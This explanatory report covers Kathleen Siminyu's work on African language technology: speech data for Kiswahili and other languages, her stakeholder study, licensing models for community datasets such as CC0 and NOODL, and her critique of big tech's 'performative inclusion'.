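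The amount of validated speech is no longer the main obstacle to speech recognition in standard Kiswahili. In 2026, CLEAR Global, a language-technology nonprofit, reported that a model trained on 200 hours of Kiswahili got 9.7% of words wrong, and that another 200 hours lowered the error rate only to 8.8%. *How Much Speech Data is Necessary for ASR in African Languages?* (Akera, Walukagga and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 50 hours of Kinyarwanda were enough to bring the rate below 13%. Recordings of dialects and older speakers would probably now help more than many more hours of young people reading standard sentences.

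Other languages are much further behind. In CLEAR Global's tests, the lowest error rate was 16% for Zulu, 25% for Kikuyu and 40% for Fulani. The Kikuyu model had about 140 hours of training data, but some recordings had no transcript and certain letters were spelled inconsistently. Even good scores can mislead. *Data Quality Issues in Multilingual Speech Datasets* (Lau, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an audit of Common Voice and two other collections, warns that poor data in some languages can create "an illusion of success".

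Siminyu told Practical AI that Kiswahili's lead could draw research and funding away from other African languages, as Western languages had done to all African languages. She also worried that parents might push their children towards Kiswahili for the sake of their careers, and that the mother tongue could come second or disappear. The gap between Kiswahili and Kikuyu is consistent with her first concern, but it doesn't show that Kiswahili's progress held Kikuyu back. This report has no comparable evidence on what parents are doing.

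Siminyu proposed using Kiswahili to build datasets for the languages around it. Speakers of those languages could translate the Kiswahili sentences already collected for Common Voice, which would produce data for machine translation, and then record their translations for speech recognition. Each community would be spared the work of finding its first text. The approach would also make the other languages depend on Kiswahili as an intermediary, much as they depend on English now.

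## What does she do at the DAIR Institute, and who does she think should control language data?

Siminyu became a researcher at the DAIR Institute after her Mozilla fellowship. No source gives her start date, but she probably joined between September 2023, when she was still at Mozilla, and 2024, when she described the DAIR job to All Tech Is Human. She still had a DAIR staff page in November 2025, but it is unclear whether she held the post in late 2026.

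Timnit Gebru, an engineer who grew up in Ethiopia, founded DAIR in 2021. Large technology companies usually build one giant model to handle many tasks and languages. DAIR says in *Alternative Tech Futures* that it builds small models for specific needs instead. The MacArthur Foundation, one of DAIR's funders, says in its profile *Building a More Equitable AI Design for Underrepresented Languages* that DAIR also trains local developers and favours data from speakers over text scraped from the web.

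DAIR lists one project for Siminyu, on "sovereign" language technologies for East African languages. The tools are meant to help people write and adapt material for online knowledge repositories, presumably sites like Wikipedia, and communities are meant to take part in design and governance. The project page, *Sovereign language technologies*, is one sentence long and names no languages or results, so it is hard to tell how far the work has got.

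According to her staff page, Siminyu works on African languages "as a form of activism". She explains this most fully in *Consultative engagement of stakeholders toward a roadmap for African language technologies* (2023), a study she led and wrote with Abbott and other colleagues. They argue that building tools for these languages is activism because digital spaces were not designed for the people who speak them. For example, spell checkers underline African languages as mistakes, autocorrect turns African names into Western words, and voice assistants make people flatten their accents.

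She told All Tech Is Human that DAIR's approach matched her own principles. Its researchers try to produce knowledge with communities, question who holds power and redistribute resources. The job also gave her a reason to study licensing, whereas at Common Voice the licence was already fixed. According to her staff page, building open datasets made her want to find licences that most benefit the people who make the data and the people it describes.

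### The 2023 study

The study appeared in the journal *Patterns* in August 2023 and lists no DAIR affiliation, so it almost certainly predates her move. Siminyu and Jade Abbott began by listing the people African-language technology might affect. They asked who would build it, use it or go without it, who might feel its effects decades later, and whom they might overlook. Masakhane members commented on the list and suggested people to interview.

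The two researchers interviewed 12 people for about an hour each. They combined the answers into personas, composite portraits of people in similar roles, but published only those of people who help develop the technology:

| Group | Work | A problem they described |
|---|---|---|
| Content creators | Write or record material in a language | Writing software handles accent marks badly and flags their own names as errors |
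| Language practitioners | Translate, transcribe and label text, or check a model's output | They start from scratch on work that software can draft in English or French |
| Content curators | Choose what goes into a dataset or publication | They rarely have legal help with copyright |
| Language technologists | Build models | Volunteers cannot label enough data |
| Language innovators | Turn the technology into products | Each new language needs another group of willing speakers |

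Siminyu and colleagues grouped the interviews into four themes: the importance of African languages to society, support for people creating content in them, the development of language technology, and the governance of language data. One interviewee described a person who could not withdraw money from a cash machine because the instructions were in complicated English. Another said that opponents of feminism argued that the idea was not African because Sesotho had no word for it.

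Translators said they were not worried about AI taking their jobs, because even basic tools for their languages didn't exist. They may feel differently now that general-purpose models have improved so much.

The paper makes 12 recommendations. It puts basic tools first, such as digital dictionaries, suitable keyboards and spell checkers that recognise African names. It also calls for more money for datasets, computational training for linguists, and AI that helps language professionals instead of replacing them. For data governance, it proposes a toolkit for ethical data collection, along with licences and funding to support legal cases against non-African corporations that use open African data. Those cases would need a licence with conditions to enforce, and CC0 has none.

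Twelve interviews can identify problems but cannot show how common they are. The interviews were all in English, and recruiting through Masakhane probably favoured people who already thought the technology worthwhile. Most interviewees also became co-authors, which gave them credit and a chance to correct the text, but made the paper less independent of the views it reports. More importantly, the paper leaves out ordinary users and people likely to go without the technology, such as refugees and people who cannot read. Siminyu and colleagues said they would report on other groups in future work.

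### Who gains from open data

Siminyu and colleagues describe a "duality" in open datasets. Opening a dataset helps African researchers who could not afford to collect their own data, but it also helps foreign companies, which have more money and computing power to turn the data into products.

Equal access to data can have unequal results. Suppose a speech dataset costs $100,000 to collect, and building a voice service with it costs another $2 million. Releasing the data saves everyone $100,000. A university in Nairobi can now study the language, and a foreign company with $2 million can launch the service, but a local start-up with $50,000 still can't afford to. By the time the start-up has raised the money, the foreign company may already have its customers. Tarkowski (2026) stresses this advantage of speed in *NOODL*, a review for the Mozilla Foundation of a new data licence.

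The argument is plausible, but the 2023 paper supports it with reasoning about unequal resources rather than a documented case. It also contains little about what speakers gain. Speakers may be better off with a foreign service if no local company was going to build one.

At a Stanford panel in March 2022, published as Magallanes Blanco, Couldry and colleagues' *Decolonizing Data, One Language at a Time* (2023), Siminyu had considered how the use of a language's data could help or harm its speakers. She said they gain access to financial services if someone uses the data to build a finance application, but suffer if someone builds something harmful. She therefore wanted communities to understand what owning their data could mean, such as a share of any profits or a say in which uses to allow. She also wanted people to have the right to opt out, since not everyone has to live in a "hyper-connected"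 world run by AI.

Others on the panel took firmer positions. Sabelo Mhlambi, who builds tools for African languages, called opening languages to the whole world "pretty dangerous" because companies could misuse them and keep most of the profit. The Kenyan writer Nanjala Nyabola had given away her project's Kiswahili vocabulary for digital rights with no conditions on its use. Siminyu's position was between theirs. She wanted more language data to be available, but on terms set by the languages' speakers.

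### Three ways to license a dataset

In early 2022, Siminyu suggested on the podcast Practical AI three sets of terms that language communities could set for the use of their data. They could allow academic but not commercial use, forbid any use until their own members could build the tools, or keep control of everything built from the data. She illustrated the last option with a language of 100,000 speakers that nobody else had cared about before its speakers made the dataset.

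Suppose the community has recorded 200 hours of speech. A doctoral student from elsewhere wants to study the recordings, a start-up founded by speakers of the language wants to sell a farming advice line, and a foreign company wants to add the language to its voice assistant.

| Terms | Student | Speakers' start-up | Foreign company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic use only | Can use it | Cannot use it for its product | Cannot use it for its product |
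| No use until members can build the tools | Has to wait | Can begin once members have the skills | Has to wait |
| Lasting community control | Needs the community's consent | Needs the community's consent | Needs the community's consent |
| CC0 | Can use it | Can use it | Can use it |

The academic licence would block the community's own start-up unless the community gave it separate permission. Waiting would protect the start-up from competition, but speakers might go years without any tools, and someone would have to decide when the wait was over. Community control is the most flexible of the three because the speakers could approve the farming line and refuse the voice assistant. It is also the most work, since someone with the authority to speak for 100,000 people has to answer every request. CC0 avoids this administration, but the community could not demand payment or block a use it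 disliked.

In the same interview, Siminyu recommended Common Voice because it saves communities from building their own recording tools and storage. She did not mention that it releases its data under CC0, which rules out all three of her options for those recordings. She presented the platform as an easy way to start, then challenged communities to think about licensing. Communities need to consider licensing first, because they cannot impose new terms on copies people have already obtained under CC0.

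Her advice is easier to reconcile for Kiswahili, because no single group could plausibly give permission for all its speakers. A small community could also put everyday sentences on Common Voice and keep its other recordings under stricter terms, though Siminyu did not suggest this.

### The Nwulite Obodo licence

The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License, or NOODL, charges only some users. Chijioke Okorie of the University of Pretoria and Melissa Omino of Strathmore University in Nairobi led its design. They and their colleagues launched it at the Deep Learning Indaba in Dakar in September 2024, according to *NOODL*, a page by CIPIT, Strathmore's centre for intellectual property and information technology law. Siminyu has spoken publicly about the licence, and one of the Pretoria groups that helped draft it profiles her on its website, but no source credits her with writing it.

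Everyone who uses a NOODL dataset has to credit its makers and share any adapted version under the same licence. Users in developing countries, which the licence defines as all those the World Bank does not class as high-income, pay nothing. Users in high-income countries first have to provide a benefit that the dataset's makers choose, which could be money, access to computers, training or a role in developing the product. Tarkowski notes that the licence has no general ban on commercial use.

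If the imagined community chose NOODL, the start-up could use the recordings for its farming line for free, while an American company would have to agree on a benefit before using them. A Chinese company would owe nothing under the terms Tarkowski reviewed in April 2026, even though China has a large AI industry. Because the terms depend on a user's country rather than its need, a rich bank in Johannesburg would also owe nothing, while a small charity in Germany would owe a benefit.

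Published summaries also disagree about where users in developing countries can use the data. CIPIT says that they must keep it within developing nations, but Chandrasekhar, in *New licensing initiatives for AI training data*, says that they can use it commercially outside Africa. The difference would matter to a Nairobi start-up with customers in London.

As of April 2026, Tarkowski knew of only one dataset licensed under NOODL, a collection of speech in Dholuo, a Kenyan language with about five million speakers. Lilian Wanzare of Maseno University led the work, and the people who made the dataset chose the licence in workshops. It is available through Mozilla's Data Collective, a newer platform meant to let providers share data and keep control of it. Mozilla now supports an alternative to the CC0 model that Siminyu worked under. It also helped develop NOODL and commissioned Tarkowski's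 review.

### Would such licences work?

Datasets become harder to combine as the number of licences grows. If a developer wants to merge NOODL recordings with a collection whose licence also requires adapted versions to keep its own terms, the merged dataset cannot follow both sets of terms, so the developer may have to leave one out. This is a serious problem for low-resource languages, where developers often need every recording they can find.

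Enforcement is even harder. A community may never find out that a company trained a model on its recordings, and if it does, it may not be able to afford a lawyer. Chandrasekhar, a legal researcher in Paris, adds that the law is unclear on whether a requirement to share on the same terms carries over from training data to a model's output.

Extra conditions can also put people off using the data. The Allen Institute for AI, an American research organisation, first released a large dataset called Dolma under a licence that required users to report what they did with it. Chandrasekhar says the Allen Institute switched to a more permissive licence after the community objected. Creative Commons had earlier tried varying terms by location with *Developing Nations 2.0 Generic*, a licence that allowed free use only in developing countries, but retired it in 2007.

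Supporters of NOODL accept that it adds work, but they see some of that work as useful because a company that has to contact a community before using its data can no longer overlook the speakers who provide it. Omino said that communities do want to share, but "the way open is existing right now is actually harming them." Okorie found that many people in language technology were using open licences without fully understanding them. She also argues that funders, who often require CC0, should give dataset makers more choice of licence.

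NOODL's creators also think having a variety of licences is worth the complications, and they don't expect every dataset to use theirs. Lelapa AI has already adapted the idea in its Esethu licence, which gives preferential terms to users in Africa rather than the whole developing world. NOODL's creators say that outreach can partly replace lawsuits as a means of enforcement.

These replies are persuasive on choice but weak on enforcement. Outreach can win over companies that are willing to ask, but Siminyu herself complained on Practical AI that well-resourced researchers take material from the web without asking. NOODL is therefore most useful to a community whose recordings are hard to find elsewhere and whose likely users care about following a licence. A community that mainly wants tools as soon as possible may do better with CC0.

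### "Performative inclusion"

Siminyu also doubts large companies' claims to include African languages. In her talk in Linz, she called this "performative inclusion", according to O' Nascimento, who was in the audience. O' Nascimento doesn't date the talk but mentions the licence from Pretoria and Strathmore, so Siminyu probably gave it after the September 2024 launch. The account includes no response from the companies.

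She criticized Meta's translation model No Language Left Behind and OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper, among others. She said such models are advertised as supporting African languages but often fall short on quality or openness about their data. To show how coverage can mislead, she cited a Masakhane audit of web text, which found sentences in the wrong language and meaningless text labelled as African languages.

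One of her examples was Lesan, a start-up that makes translation software for Ethiopian languages. She said Meta had used Lesan's benchmark without citing it, and that Lesan then lost funding because investors wrongly thought Meta had solved the problem. If so, an exaggerated claim of inclusion directly harmed an African company. But her account is second-hand, and Lesan's co-founder, Asmelash Teka Hadgu, is also a DAIR fellow, as Rebernik noted in a profile for Design Observer. The MacArthur Foundation reports that Lesan's system has outperformed Google's and Microsoft's in Amharic and Tigrinya, which supports the view that big companies had not solved the problem, but the foundation gives no scores and does not mention Meta's model.

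She also described Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that kept control of its language recordings and trained members of its own community to build tools with them. Te Hiku warns in its licence that simply making the data open would allow Māori to be "colonised digitally". Siminyu said OpenAI's Whisper nevertheless came to include Māori, with no credit to the community and no clear account of where the data came from. This doesn't show that OpenAI used Te Hiku's recordings, but a licence covers only a community's own dataset, and a company can still build a model of the language from other sources.

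Whisper and No Language Left Behind both date from 2022, and the leading models of 2026 are far more capable in general. CLEAR Global still found large gaps between African languages in 2026, but it tested models trained for particular languages, so its results don't show how well the leading companies' newest models perform. Her criticism of quality was reasonable for the systems she named, but applying it to their successors would require new tests. Poor results also don't prove that inclusion is "performative", because a company may make a sincere effort and still do badly.

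Her criticism would still partly apply to better models. She told All Tech Is Human that many attempts at inclusion are "superficial" because they add people to technology whose foundations were built without them. She wants societies at the margins to be able to invent their own foundational technologies. A foreign company's Kikuyu model could be very useful to Kikuyu speakers but still fall short of that standard if they had no control over it.

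African ownership doesn't guarantee that control either, because African owners' terms can also obstruct people trying to build tools for African languages. Siminyu told the Linz audience that a private Kenyan media company had asked for $30,000 for 8,000 sentences scraped from its content. The two sides eventually agreed on $5,000 just so that the researchers could publish their work. A South African broadcaster refused to share its multilingual news archive even for academic use, citing commercial concerns.
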